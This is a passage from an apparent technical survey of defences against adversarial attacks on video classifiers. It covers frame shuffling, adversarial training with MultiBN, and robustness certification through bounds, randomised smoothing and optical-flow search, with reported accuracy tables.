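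Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, point out that AdvIT detects an attack but doesn't recover the correct label. They describe another defence that rebuilds attacked frames from clean neighbouring frames. This defence works only if there are clean frames nearby, and fast motion makes them poorer substitutes.

### Shuffling the frames

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed defending video classifiers by changing the order of a video's frames. They took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four 3D CNNs classified correctly, and replaced each video with copies of one of its frames. The networks still classified 62% to 69% of these motionless videos correctly, so they seemed to rely heavily on objects and backgrounds. The defence uses this weakness,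 since changing the frame order might disrupt an adversarial perturbation more than it disrupts recognition of the video.

The defence builds a shuffled video from short runs of $h_2$ consecutive frames, each starting up to $h_1$ frames earlier or later in the original than in the shuffled video. For example, with $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 3$, the run that fills positions 10 to 12 may start at any frame from 6 to 14 except 10. The defence makes ten shuffled videos this way and combines the network's predictions for them. The table gives accuracy under the repeated gradient-sign attack, with each pixel value changed by at most 4 levels.

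| Network | Clean, shuffled | Gradient-sign attack, no defence | Gradient-sign attack, shuffled | Adaptive attack, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

The adaptive attack, expectation over transformation, looks for a perturbation that works on average over many random shuffles. On all four networks, it did less damage than the attack that ignored the defence. As with the end-to-end attack on the feedback network CNN-F, this suggests the adaptive attack was poorly optimised. Hwang and colleagues suggest there are too many possible orders for the attack to cover. The results therefore don't show how well shuffling resists an adaptive attacker.

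Another experiment in the same paper suggests a better attack. When Hwang and colleagues added one fixed pattern to every frame, without shuffling, I3D's accuracy fell to 17.9% and X3D's to 8.3%. Shuffling can't disrupt this pattern because it is the same in every frame. They did not report testing the defence against this attack.

Plinskiy and colleagues found that shuffling gave almost no benefit against the gradient-sign attack, which succeeded on 92.8% of correctly classified videos with shuffling and 93.0% without it. Shuffling helped more against one of their other attacks, lowering that attack's success rate from 87.5% to 66.3%.

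Several differences could explain the conflict. Plinskiy and colleagues allowed changes of 8 levels instead of 4 and averaged the results over many kinds of model. Hwang and colleagues also chose $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately for each network, based on its results against the same gradient-sign attack. Perhaps most important, Plinskiy and colleagues' policy is to test a defence adaptively if gradients can pass through it, as they can with shuffling. Their results table doesn't mark which rows are adaptive, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. At best, the original result shows that shuffling protects some 3D CNNs from attackers who don't expect it.

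Shuffling frames may protect recurrent models even less. Each frame keeps its perturbation when it moves, so the CNN in a CNN+LSTM produces the same corrupted encoding wherever the frame ends up in the sequence. Shuffling could disrupt only the part of the attack that depends on the order of the encodings.

The shuffling defence is also poorly suited to rapid motion. Hwang and colleagues made artificial videos in which only the direction of movement identified the class. When they shuffled all eight frames of each video, a 3D CNN classified 28.7% of the videos correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A live system would also have to wait for later frames before it could shuffle them.

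### Adversarial training on video

For a video classifier, adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the error low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

$L$ is the error on the correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change $\delta$ may make to any pixel value. The inner maximisation takes repeated gradient-sign steps, so each training step needs several extra passes through the network.

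Kinfu and Vidal looked for the step size that makes an attack strongest, using a 3D CNN called 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101. The best step size was about $0.2(\epsilon+1)$, which is 1.8 for a budget of $\epsilon = 8$ levels. Much smaller steps produced weak attacks. Steps of at least $2\epsilon$ all had about the same effect, since one such step takes a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. A test with a badly chosen step size can therefore make a video model look more robust than it is.

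They then trained the network with different budgets and step sizes. The table gives its accuracy on clean videos and under attacks with the best step size.

| Training | Clean | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels | 15 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Budget 4, step 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| Budget 8, step 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
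| Budget 8, step 1.8 | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| Budget 12, step 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |

Kinfu and Vidal concluded that a smaller training budget can give better robustness, but it does not always do so. A budget of 8 beat a budget of 12 against attacks of 4 and 8 levels, performed about equally at 12 levels, and did worse at 15. Reducing the budget from 8 to 4 gained only 0.6 percentage points against the weakest attack and lost 3.4 against attacks of 8 levels.

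The last row suggests that starting with strong attacks was the problem. Raising the budget gradually to 12 gave better results at every level than training at 12 throughout. When Kinfu and Vidal lowered the budget from 12 to 0, accuracy under attacks of 12 levels was only 6.6%. Even the best of these schedules reduced clean accuracy by 31 points, and the resulting model failed on seven in ten videos under attacks of 8 levels.

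Adding a generator network that cleans each video before classification gave much higher scores. When the generator and classifier were trained together, accuracy was 81.1% on clean videos and 63.8% under attacks of 8 levels. But the test attacks did not target the generator, so these scores don't measure robustness to an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker could compute gradients through both networks to look for perturbations that still work after cleaning.

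Training against one kind of attack also leaves gaps, as Pavlitskaya and colleagues found with temporal detectors. Lo and Patel addressed this with MultiBN, which changes the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale each feature using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean videos and 2 on attacked ones. If training uses equal numbers of both, a shared layer learns a mean of 1, which is wrong for both. MultiBN instead has separate normalisation layers for clean videos, for small or sparse pixel changes, and for visible changes such as stickers. A selector network estimates the attack type and weights the layers accordingly. All the other weights are shared, so the extra layers add little to the cost.

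Lo and Patel trained MultiBN on two attacks, one that spread small changes over the whole video and one that perturbed a rectangle in each frame. They also tested it on two attacks absent from its training, perturbed borders and scattered altered pixels. They report better robustness across attack types and higher accuracy on clean videos than earlier training methods achieved. The selector is a possible weak point, since an adaptive attacker could try to make it classify an attacked video as clean.

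The evidence on adversarial training for recurrent networks conflicts. In Rosenberg and colleagues' tests, adversarial training protected an LSTM from an adaptive attack less than any other defence did. But in Zhang and colleagues' robot-control experiments, LSTM policies gained more from training with an adversary than feedforward policies did. One likely reason is that Rosenberg and colleagues generated their attacked examples once, before training, while the robots' adversary kept learning as the policy changed. A network trained on a fixed set of examples can learn to resist them but remain vulnerable to new ones.

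### Proving that an attack cannot succeed

The attacks in these tests may have missed a perturbation that works. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a certain distance of an input changes the model's answer.

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, describe an earlier method for recurrent networks, POPQORN, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input. The difficulty lies in the curved functions inside the network. If the input $z$ to a tanh unit must lie between $l$ and $u$, two straight lines can enclose that part of the curve:

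$$a_L z + b_L \;\le\; \tanh(z) \;\le\; a_U z + b_U \qquad \text{for } l \le z \le u$$

Substituting such bounds step by step gives lower and upper limits for each class score. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

The bounds loosen over time because each state carries its uncertainty into the next. Suppose the lines add a gap of 0.01 at every step and the recurrent weights pass on 90% of the previous gap. The total levels off just below 0.1. If the weights instead enlarge the gap by 10% at each step, it reaches 0.16 after ten steps and 4.4 after forty. A tanh unit's output can only vary between −1 and 1, so a gap of 4.4 gives no information. In practice the gap grows even faster, because a wider range for $z$ forces the lines further apart. LSTMs are harder to bound because they multiply gates by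 memory contents, and both may be uncertain. If a bound is too loose, the method can't prove the network safe, though the network may still be robust.

Randomised smoothing avoids working through the recurrence. It classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer, so it can be applied to any classifier. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

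$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For long inputs, this guarantee is small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. C3D's input contains about 600,000 values, and changing all of them by one level out of 255 produces a perturbation of length 3.0. The guarantee covers a uniform change of only about a fifth of a level, or about three quarters of a level if the attacker alters a single frame. Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than guaranteed radii. In their tests, smoothing raised I3D's accuracy under the gradient-sign attack from 0.3% to 44.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 100% to 77.9%.

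Pixel distance is also a poor measure of movement. If a vertical edge between black and white shifts by one pixel in one C3D frame, 336 values change completely, which gives an L2 distance of about 18. A guarantee with a radius of 0.58 does not cover even this slight motion.

Wu and Kwiatkowska therefore measured perturbations by how much they change the optical flow between frames. For a given video, they looked for the maximum safe radius, the distance to the nearest altered flow sequence that changes the answer. Their search divides the space of possible flows into a grid with spacing $\tau$ and checks points on it. If $F$ is the distance to the nearest grid point that changes the answer and $w$ is the width of a grid cell, the true radius satisfies

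$$F - \tfrac{1}{2}w \;\le\; \text{maximum safe radius} \;\le\; F$$

The method uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each class score can change, to rule out wrong answers between grid points. Suppose the correct class leads another class by 2 points and neither score can change by more than 10 points per unit of distance. The lead can then shrink by at most 20 points per unit, so a grid width of 0.1 is fine enough under the method's condition. Grid points with smaller leads would need a finer grid.

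They describe the search as a cooperative game. One player picks a flow between two frames, and the other picks which parts of it to change by $\tau$. A gradient-based search looks for successful attacks, and the distance to any it finds is an upper bound on the safe radius. A second search, based on A*, works outwards from the original video, and the distance it covers without finding a wrong answer is a lower bound. Both bounds can only improve as the searches continue.

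Wu and Kwiatkowska applied this to networks that combine a CNN with an RNN, using UCF101, and showed the two bounds converging. The lower bound takes more computation. A 16-frame video of 100 by 100 pixels has 15 flows and 150,000 flow positions. The two players together have 300,000 possible single changes, which can be paired in about 45 billion ways.

The guarantee also depends on a relation that Wu and Kwiatkowska do not derive. Their Lipschitz condition limits distance in the input video, while the grid measures distance in optical flow, and how the two relate depends on how the flow is computed. Rapid motion makes this relation harder to establish, because flow estimates are least reliable under blur and large displacements.
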